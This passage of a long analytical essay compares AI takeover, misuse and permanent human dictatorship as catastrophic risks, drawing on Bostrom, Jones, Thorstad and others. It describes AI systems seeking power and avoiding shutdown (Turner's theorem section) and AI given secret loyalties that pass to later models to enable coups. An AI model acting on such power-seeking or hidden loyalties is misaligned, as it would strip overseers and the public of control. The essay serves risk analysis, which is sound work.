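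He does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. When readers took the paper that way, he replied that the simple model only shows the level of risk below which launching raises life expectancy, under its assumptions. The model leaves out how the benefits are shared and whether a person's thousandth year of life is worth as much as their next one. The paper also says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

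### What discounting and diminishing returns change

People often care less about benefits in the distant future. Economists call this pure time preference, and Bostrom uses 3% a year as a medium rate. At that rate, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years of life today, and a 40-year life is worth about 18. His formulas then give a break-even risk of 44% instead of 97%. With this discounting, a bloodless takeover is also 44% as bad as extinction, so the number of people a takeover would kill matters again.

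He also accounts for diminishing returns to longer life, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Drawing on health research, he assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74, which makes a 1,400-year life about 14 times as valuable as a 40-year one instead of 35 times. The table applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

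| Assumption | Break-even risk that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, all counted equally | 97% |
| Only 60 years of life, all counted equally | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good after a successful launch | 72% |
| The same, with diminishing returns as well | 61% |

These figures are all far above what most people would tolerate from any other technology. They are also quite sensitive to the assumptions, so there is no good reason to treat 97% as the main result.

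### How long to wait

A real decision would rarely be between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r, while people die at a yearly rate m₀ before launch and m₁ after a successful one. It is best to launch once the risk falls to:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

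At that point, another year of safety research prevents exactly as much loss as another year of ordinary deaths causes. With his values of 1/40 for m₀ and 1/1,400 for m₁, and a starting risk of 50% chosen for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 700 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 774 years |
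| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 910 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% | 1,231 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 1,330 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because research that makes hardly any difference isn't worth waiting for and research that works quickly doesn't require a long wait.

Faster safety research would add much more to life expectancy than choosing the best date to launch superintelligence. If the risk falls by 5% a year, waiting for the best date adds 74 years compared with launching immediately. If the risk fell by 50% a year, people could expect another 457 years on top of that. So even someone who wants superintelligence soon for the sake of people alive today should want a lot more spent on making it safe.

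Discounting lengthens the wait if life after launch is longer but not better. At 3% a year, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes 11.3 years. If life after launch would also be much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because a person who cares less about the distant future wants the improvement sooner. Diminishing returns usually lengthen the wait, because they make people less willing to gamble the years they already expect to have.

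Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before the final system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work, so he expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress. He assumes about a year of fast progress after that, then several years of slower progress, and very little from then on. In many of his scenarios it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This result depends heavily on his assumption of an early burst of progress.

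Bostrom also models safety tests. He supposes that developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail each test. In his model, it's better to let the results decide the launch date, earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing, than to fix the date in advance. This only works if the people in charge are willing to stop when a test goes badly.

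A pause meant to prevent AI takeover could also increase the danger of misuse or power concentration. Bostrom warns that governments might exempt military projects from a pause, which could make a coup easier, or build a powerful surveillance system to enforce the pause. A pause would also give terrorists more time to misuse existing AI before more advanced systems could help defend against such attacks.

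His models also show why people alive today would disagree about when to launch. A person with five years left to live would gain life expectancy from a launch with up to a 99.6% risk of killing everyone, but for someone with 60 years left the limit is 95.7%. Old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch, so Bostrom argues that a government that gave extra weight to the worst off would launch sooner. That conclusion changes if a life is more or less complete at 70, because the old would then gain little and the young could lose their chance to reach that age. He rejects that view, arguing that old age looks unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness.

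A short delay would still harm people alive today far less than a takeover would. If superintelligence were otherwise going to go well, each of them would lose about 34 years on average from a one-year delay, compared with 1,360 years from a bloodless takeover. The delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a takeover by about 2.5 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today can therefore consistently rank takeover as the worst risk, support a pause of a year or two, and oppose a pause of half a century.

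### Jones's economic model

The economist Charles Jones reached similar conclusions from standard growth models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He first supposes that using advanced AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1%. The right choice depends on how quickly extra income stops making people better off, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma).

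If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they already are. It is then best to use the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is best not to use the AI for either value of γ.

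People value their lives more as they get richer. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person spends in a year. Someone with several televisions gains little from another one, but would lose everything they enjoy by dying.

In a second model, Jones considers a single gamble when people start using the AI. He compares an AI that only raises incomes with one that also halves death rates, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking, with the future discounted at 1% a year before accounting for deaths.

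| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Unless γ is close to 1, even unlimited income justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one. Jones explains that mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", so a person who might die of cancer can trade that risk directly against the risk of being killed by AI. This suggests that the extra years are the most important benefit people would lose, and that the ranking of a bloodless takeover depends on whether AI would really have cured ageing. Bostrom's risk limits are so high partly because he assumes a gain of 1,360 years, while Jones assumes only 100.

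Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who haven't been born yet. If AI brings only higher incomes, this makes him much more cautious, and the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls. But if AI also halves death rates, the acceptable risk goes above 90% at a very low discount rate, because every later generation would live longer. In a simpler version with no discounting and the same number of births every year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

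These results assume a choice between using AI now and never using it. If people could wait 50 years for a safe version, nearly all of those later generations would still get the longer lives, and taking a large risk today would gain them very little. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay while the risk can still be lowered, and says his calculations apply once it can't. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) added pauses to the model. A coding error affected its original results, and the version corrected in August 2025 shows that pausing is best in some cases.

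A related paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), models humanity's interests separately from those of individuals. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. He warns that better safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because they could persuade such people to launch AGI earlier.

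Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), supports spending more on safety without assuming 1,400-year lives. Jones notes that US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a death risk of roughly 0.3%.

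### Objections and replies

Many readers objected that Bostrom's model leaves out most of what living people care about. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that the model measures people's wellbeing and largely ignores their preferences. He thinks that if you asked an average person how big a risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would find the question crazy and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Other critics pointed out that people want their children to have good lives and don't want the world to end.

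Bostrom does consider people's concern for others. Grandparents might want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, and grandchildren might want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This is a fair answer about families, but it doesn't address people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. Because these people are alive today, a person-affecting view can count their preferences without giving any weight to unborn people. Counting them makes extinction worse than the total years of life lost.

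One reader reran the basic timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, giving up a tenth of the 774-year life expectancy allows a wait of about 22 years instead of 9, and cuts the risk at launch from 32% to 16%. If most people have even a slight preference of this kind, Bostrom's best launch dates are much too early.

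Häggström also complains that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone takes such a risk. The surgery comparison has a serious weakness here, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could refuse the launch of superintelligence, and no break-even figure can fix that. The consent objection also applies to long delays, with less force, since dying people haven't agreed to wait.

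Häggström suspects that Bostrom can disown the conclusions whenever he likes by saying he was only working out what follows from one ethical view. Bostrom has more or less said that. He told readers he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or endorse it all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. His critics answered that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, however happy the last generation was. They also complained that sentences such as the one about surgery don't say "if you hold this view". That complaint seems right, but it is no reason to reject the calculations.

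A reader raised a different objection, based on a footnote. Bostrom's probability of doom can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill, so in the simplest model a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would think it monstrous to accept the second deal. The reader added that the first deal is worse for anyone who cares even a little about future generations, because under the second the surviving 3% could have descendants.

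Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. He added that the second deal leaves some people with vastly more than others, which matters to people who care about equality. Neither point fully answers the objection that the first deal is also terrible. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people instinctively disagree, and that following their instincts would mean accepting less risk. The formulas for d earlier in this section have the same weakness.

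Some readers thought Bostrom had ignored other ways to live longer, such as ordinary medical research, which might slow ageing, and cryonics, which preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. He agreed that progress on either would be a reason to wait longer, but said that medical progress had been slow and that few people choose cryonics. He does test what happens if death rates fall before launch. In one example, a treatment due within five years would cut age-related decline by 90%. People would then lose less by waiting 50 years for superintelligence than they would by waiting ten years without the treatment. Bostrom does not estimate how likely such treatments are.

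That estimate could matter a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary medicine has a 20% chance of giving people alive today 1,400-year lives without superintelligence. Their life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 312 years, and the simplest model's break-even risk would fall from 97% to 78%. A hostile takeover would presumably end that medical research, so they would still lose 1,360 years or more. Better prospects for ordinary medicine therefore make a takeover more like extinction and a pause less like it.

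The remaining objection is that death isn't the worst outcome. Several critics feared that a few powerful people would use obedient AI to dominate everyone else, perhaps for centuries, and that some of these rulers would be cruel. Others replied that the rich would have no economic reason to enslave people once machines did all the work. Bostrom's model has no outcome worse than death, and it assumes that everyone benefits equally from a successful launch. If only one person in ten received the long life, the average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%.

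### Very long lives make the stakes enormous

Even on a person-affecting view, tiny chances of a vast future may outweigh everything else if people alive today could live for an extremely long time. Bostrom made the core of this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he argued that advanced technology might let some living people survive long enough to use the resources of other stars. He thought it would be unwise to put the chance of that below about 1%.

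If there were a 1% chance that everyone alive today would live for a million years, their life expectancy would rise by about 10,000 years, or 250 times the 40 years they expect now. Across eight billion people, that is 80 trillion life-years, compared with the 320 billion that would be lost if everyone died today and nobody's life could be extended. On this assumption, a takeover that killed no one but ruled out such long lives would be a far greater loss than any ordinary mass killing, even counting only people alive today.

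Beings in distant parts of the universe may come into existence whatever we do, because nothing we do can affect them until a signal or spacecraft from Earth arrives. Necessitarians would therefore have to count them too. If those beings live for a very long time, humanity's descendants could eventually help or harm huge numbers of them. Existing people might also copy their minds into computers. If each copy counts as a continuation of the original person, as Lefty and Righty arguably continue Anna, the interests of people alive today could multiply almost without limit.

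These possibilities are speculative, and the numbers shrink if extra years become less valuable or people discount the future heavily. At a 3% annual discount rate, even an endless life is worth only about 33 years of life today. But someone who rejects discounting and gives weight to unlikely outcomes still faces enormous stakes when counting only people alive today.

In Bostrom's formula, longer lives make little difference to how long we should wait before launching. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years if people would live for 1,400 years and 9.1 years if they would live forever. A longer life makes dying before the launch worse, but it makes a failed launch worse by almost the same proportion. The formula therefore doesn't support some readers' assumption that using a million or a billion years instead of 1,400 would almost always make it best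 to launch immediately.

Someone who holds the total view can accept a much longer delay. People who die during the delay are a loss on that view too, but others will take their place, and the future may last billions of years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a very long delay could be justified on an impersonal view if it made extinction less likely. If only people alive today count, about 2.5% of those who could have benefited die during each year of delay.

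## The longtermist case for putting extinction and takeover first

If future people count as much as people alive today, a few years' delay hardly matters, but anything that permanently ends or ruins the future is an enormous loss. On this view, extinction and AI takeover rank far above a plague that most people survive. Some of the strongest objections are to the argument's factual claims rather than its ethics.

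### The argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A life matters equally whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
2. Humanity could last so long, and grow so large, that nearly everyone who will ever live is still to come.
3. A catastrophe that permanently ends or ruins the future therefore does far more harm than one from which humanity recovers.
4. People today can change the probability of such a catastrophe.
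5. Even a small cut in that probability therefore does more good than almost anything else they could do.

The first step is ethical, and the last assumes that it is right to multiply small probabilities by large values. The other steps are mostly factual.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, humanity would lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling them. Bostrom still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckoned that cutting existential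 risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. But for someone who counts only people alive today, a one-year delay would have to cut the chance of a bloodless takeover by about 2.5 percentage points to be worthwhile.

Bostrom's figure holds only if waiting is safe. If, for illustration, humanity had a 1% chance per century of destroying itself in some other way, a one-century delay would cancel the whole gain. His conclusion still holds for delays of years or decades, which he thought were the only ones people could realistically cause.

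Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) made the same case without assuming space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be ten quadrillion (10¹⁶) future lives. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He didn't mean it as an absolute principle, since people have other moral aims.

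The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill turned this into a general claim about what matters most. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are close to the best for the far future and do most of their good there. They think this holds even if the far future is taken to start as late as a hundred years from now. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* gives one of their population estimates. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with at least ten billion lives per century:

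0.001 × 10,000,000 centuries × 10,000,000,000 lives = 100 trillion lives

The estimated 100 trillion future lives are 12,500 times the number of people alive now. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million of those lives on average. The estimate leaves out the possibility that humanity settles space or creates conscious computer programs. According to the *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate that includes these possibilities is at least 10²⁴ lives.

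### Why takeover scores far above most misuse

The argument replaces the death share d with the future share w in the ranking rule. In the earlier illustration, there is a 5% chance of a takeover that kills everyone and a 20% chance that misuse causes a plague that kills a tenth of humanity. Measured in expected deaths, the takeover risk is 2.5 times as bad. If the takeover would destroy all of the future's value and the plague 0.5% of it, the takeover risk scores 0.05 and the plague risk 0.001, making the takeover risk 50 times as bad. Even a plague that was certain to happen would score the same as a 0.5% chance of takeover.

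A takeover that killed no one but wasted the rest of the future would score the same 0.05. Misuse gets a high score only if it could kill everyone or leave civilisation unable to recover. A 0.1% chance that misuse causes extinction would count for as much as the 20% chance of the plague. A longtermist working on misuse would therefore concentrate on the worst pathogens, even if smaller outbreaks were far more likely.

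The weak point in this comparison is the assumption that a takeover destroys everything of value. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AI systems, so he wouldn't automatically count the death of every human as extinction. Depending on what the AI systems would do with the future, a takeover could instead be what he calls a "flawed realization", in which civilisation reaches its technological peak but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. A permanent dictatorship might also belong in that category, which is why some longtermists rank it alongside takeover.

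### Thorstad's simplest model

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and questions the arithmetic. His paper *High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model, which he credited to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, that every century carries the same risk, r, of an existential catastrophe, and that every such catastrophe is an extinction. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

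v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it secures this century's value and the expected value of everything afterwards, which together come to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The gain is therefore:

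fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out, so halving a 20% risk and halving a 2% risk are each worth half a century of human life. A higher risk makes the reduction larger in percentage points, but it shortens the expected future by the same factor.

In this model, cutting this century's risk is worth at most v, the value of one century, however long the future could be. With ten billion lives per century, cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would save a hundredth of a life. Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than that. If the cut is a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth 100 times less when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%. Greater danger therefore weakens the longtermist case in this model, although people who think humanity is in great danger often take that as a reason to be longtermists.

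The model changes the ranking of the sources of risk much less than it changes the comparison with poverty. With ten billion lives per century and a 20% risk each century, the expected number of future lives is 40 billion instead of 100 trillion. The table applies this to the takeover and plague examples above, counting each life equally.

| Who counts | Expected lives lost to takeover | Expected lives lost to plague | Ratio |
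|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 0.4 billion | 0.16 billion | 2.5 |
| Also 40 billion future people | 2.4 billion | 0.2 billion | 12 |
| Also 100 trillion future people | 5 trillion | 0.1 trillion | 50 |

Someone convinced by Thorstad's model should still rank this takeover well above this plague. The model also can't change how a takeover ranks against an extinction caused by misuse, because humanity would lose the same future in either case.

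Work on one danger is worth less when other dangers are high. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) re-examined a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. In their most favourable case, each year of life saved cost 12.5 cents. The cost rose to $50 when Thorstad included a total risk of 20% per century from all sources, and to $250 when he assumed that the money would affect only this century's risk. Leading health charities save a year of life for about $100. Someone who expects an AI takeover soon should therefore put less value on preventing extinction from an engineered virus, since the people saved may lose their future anyway. The same applies to preventing takeover if extinction from a virus is likely.

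### Risk has to fall sharply and stay low

Longtermists can object that future centuries may be worth more than this one, because more people will live better lives. Thorstad tested this by letting each century be worth more than the last. At a constant risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5 times as much as this century if value grows linearly, 4.5 times as much if it grows with the square of time, and about 60 times as much if it grows with the cube, as it might if people settled space in every direction. These gains are substantial but far from astronomical, because humanity probably wouldn't survive long enough to enjoy most of the growth. Without growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century would be worth only five-ninths as much as this century.

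The astronomical conclusion therefore needs what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the future after it is worth V, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The first part is always less than v. The second can be enormous, but only if V is enormous and humanity has a good chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table shows the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, measured in present centuries.

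| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to the situation of a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, they should do a great deal to survive it. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

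Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on a similar unstated condition, because it treats a tiny cut in risk as a tiny chance of securing the entire billion years. If the risk stayed constant, it would have to be below two in a million per century for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

The longtermist case can rest on a small chance that risk is high now and will be very low later. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 1% chance to a future in which the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000 centuries in that future, and so about 160 centuries on average. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk doesn't strengthen the case in this way, because in the simplest model cutting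 this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv at any level of risk, where v is the value of one century.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none of them strong enough:

- Humanity may become wiser. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would cut risk by the huge factor required. Uniting all countries, for example, would make governments care about more people, but by a factor of 20 at most.
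- Richer societies may spend more on safety. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner built a model in which risk rises with consumption, then falls towards zero as people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that most of the risk comes from new technology, not from consumption, and that real governments won't spend the ideal amount.
- People may settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids, but a hostile superintelligence or a determined terrorist could probably reach Mars too.

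### Could safe AI end the dangerous period?

The fourth reason, which matters most here, is that safe and very capable AI could itself reduce the risk. It could spot a new virus early and design a vaccine in days, check that countries were keeping their treaties, and stop anyone from building a hostile AI system. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that a single entity might gain control of civilisation and manage existential risks for everyone. Thorstad leaves this argument for another occasion, saying that answering it would require settling too many questions about AI for one paper.

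If the reply works, it strengthens the case for putting takeover first. The dangerous period might last only decades, and its outcome would depend largely on whether the first very capable AI systems were safe. Takeover would then be a one-time risk before a long and secure future, rather than one that recurs every century.

The reply faces two difficulties. First, the risk would have to stay below one in 10,000 per century, through every change of government and technology, for the future to last even a million years on average. Second, an AI system able to stop every dangerous project on Earth would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, which could produce a permanent tyranny instead of a safe world. Neither difficulty rules out a long safe period. Giving it less than a 1% chance is hard to justify, and the illustration above suggests that 1% may be enough to make preventing takeover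 extremely valuable.

### The size of the future population

Thorstad's 2023 paper also challenges the population figures. MacAskill has imagined ten billion people living on Earth for another 500 million years, which would mean 50 quadrillion future lives. But the worldwide birth rate has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and the population shrinks if the rate stays below about two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if it settles at 1.66, only about 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born.

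A shrinking population would narrow the gap between takeover and the plague more than the simplest model suggests. If there are 30 billion future people and the plague still destroys 0.5% of the future, the illustrative takeover is about ten times as bad as the plague. But if the population never recovers its old size, a plague that kills a tenth of people may also eliminate a tenth of future lives. The ratio then falls to 2.5, the same as when only people alive today count. Thorstad cites work by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, who argue that wars and famines in the next few decades could eliminate between a hundredth and a tenth as many future lives as extinction would.

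Forecasts of birth rates over many centuries are very uncertain, and small groups with large families could reverse the decline, although Thorstad gives reasons to doubt that they will. The figures also cover only biological humans. He points out that digital minds might be much more likely than people to fill the available space, and that anyone who values populations of digital minds may want to prioritize their safety, even if that is somewhat worse for future humans.

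### Is a takeover likely enough?

Thorstad's other objection, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), disputes a leading argument for expecting a takeover at all, rather than the value of the future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of that argument resembles the earlier four-step argument for AI takeover. Carlsmith adds that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look good enough to use, and that the complete disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that someone who agrees with Narveson could reject the last claim, but he instead questions the claim that AI agents would seek power.

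The usual reason to expect an AI takeover is that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals would all want it. Thorstad replies that an agent won't necessarily do whatever it takes to get something useful. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To expect a catastrophe, we need to believe that many AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

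He then turns to a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). They studied agents that move between states and collect a reward in each. For most ways of distributing the rewards, an agent does better by moving to states that leave it more options. Being shut down leaves it none, so most such agents would avoid shutdown. Thorstad makes two main replies:

- Designers could replace the "off" state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, which the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to go there and stay. If that sounds absurd, counting options is a poor way to predict what an intelligent agent will do.
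- The theorem covers all the ways of shuffling an agent's rewards, but training doesn't choose rewards by shuffling. A person who could either help an old lady across the road or rob her doesn't become more likely to hurt her when blackmail and murder are added to the list, even though most shuffles of his values would now favour a crime.

Thorstad also argues that language models understand human values too well to misread an instruction disastrously. He told GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model, that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because it shows only that the model can recognise the objection. An agent trained to pursue a goal for months might not act on it.

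The objections to Turner's theorem are stronger, but they show only that it doesn't establish a high probability of takeover. Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that the probability is low. Suppose a reader lowers their estimate from 5% to 0.5%. On the illustrative figures, takeover still scores five times as high as the plague measured by w, but only a quarter as high measured by deaths. The longtermist ranking changes only if the probability falls below 0.1%. So a factual doubt might lower takeover's rank for someone who counts deaths but not for a longtermist.

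### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

Even if all the figures are right, some people reject the way longtermists combine them. Bostrom's largest estimate in 2013 was 10⁵² future lives, most of them lived by computer simulations of human brains. Even if that estimate had only a 1% chance of being correct, he argued, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth far more than saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit can outweigh any certain good. Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have argued that a reasonable person may ignore very small probabilities.

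Longtermists can reply that the probabilities in the case of AI aren't tiny. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of takeover, and that a large government programme could cut it to 4%, is relying on a one-in-a-hundred chance that the programme prevents it. People buy insurance against less likely events, so rejecting fanaticism gives this person no reason to ignore takeover.

The reply works better for governments than for an individual donor, whose gift might lower the risk by less than one in a billion. It also addresses only the chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the chance that the future will be as large as longtermists hope may be small too. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 100 trillion future lives depends on a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years. Most people who ignore tiny probabilities would probably still count a chance of that size. The much larger totals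 depend on people settling the galaxy or creating vast numbers of conscious computer programs. Leaving those out makes the future far smaller, but with 100 trillion future lives the illustrative takeover is still about 50 times as bad as the plague.

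## The longtermist case for ranking permanent human control alongside takeover

A longtermist could rank a bloodless dictatorship alongside an AI takeover if the dictatorship lasted. A regime that falls after ten years may hardly change the long-term future, but one that lasts for a billion years would rule nearly everyone who will ever live, and their lives may be far worse than they could have been.

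No government has ever lasted anything like that long. The argument therefore depends on whether advanced AI could make a regime permanent.

### How AI could make a regime last

The physicist Jess Riedel, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, uses a narrower definition of lock-in than the earlier one. He applies the term when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, is the world's single highest authority and has values that never change.

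Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman explain how this could happen in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Regimes usually change because their founders' aims get lost, their servants stop obeying or their leaders die. AGI could remove all these causes.

A regime could use digital records to preserve its founders' aims. Judges can reinterpret a written constitution, and the people who remember what it was meant to say eventually die. Software can copy a digital record exactly and repair damage by comparing the copies. For illustration, if a regime kept ten copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaced lost copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. Even over a billion years, the chance of losing the record would be only about one in 100 billion. A war or a software flaw might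 destroy every copy at once, so the true risk would be higher. The record might also include a simulation of a human mind, which later AI systems could ask what the founders would have wanted.

The regime also needs obedient soldiers, police and officials, and people in these jobs may refuse an order or join a revolt. AI systems could do all of these jobs, and the regime could make millions of copies of one that had proved loyal. If the copies changed as they learned from experience, the regime could periodically reset them to the original version and have them check each other.

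A dictatorship's remaining weakness is that its leader will die. His successor may reverse his policies, or rivals may fight to replace him. An AI system doesn't age, so a dictator could avoid a succession crisis by leaving power to one that shares his goals.

A regime with all these advantages could still lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's conclusion therefore applies to an institution strong enough to defend itself against every rival, for example because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. They argue that such an institution could pursue its aims for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this would be technically feasible, not that it will happen.

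The argument also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. If developers never manage this, a would-be dictator who handed his army and police to AI systems could easily lose power to them in an AI takeover. Permanent human rule is therefore a danger mainly if alignment goes fairly well.

### How a small group could take power

In the past, people planning a coup have needed the help of many others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, identify three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

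- A head of state or company boss could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally and not to the law.
- Someone who helps to build AI systems could give them secret loyalties that tests don't reveal. If those systems then helped to design the next generation, they could pass the loyalties on.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into other people's computers.

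These advantages could lead to a coup in several ways. Military AI systems with hidden loyalties might turn on the government that bought them. A company might use AI and robots to build its own armed force. An elected leader might get rid of courts, journalists and officials one at a time, using AI to do the work of everyone who resigned in protest.

Most of these routes lead to control of one country. A coup in a small country would probably make little difference to the far future. The danger is greatest in a country that leads the world in AI, since its new rulers might dominate other countries before they caught up.

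Some precautions reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover. An audit for secret loyalties might also find goals that nobody intended, and better computer security makes it harder for a person or an AI system to tamper with a model. Other measures can reduce one risk but increase the other. Merging all advanced AI development into one national project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make the project's leaders extremely powerful.

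### Setting the weight

To compare a coup with the other dangers, a longtermist needs its future share, w. If we ignore the effects of regimes that eventually fall, this is:

w = (chance that control becomes permanent) × (share of the future's value lost if it does)

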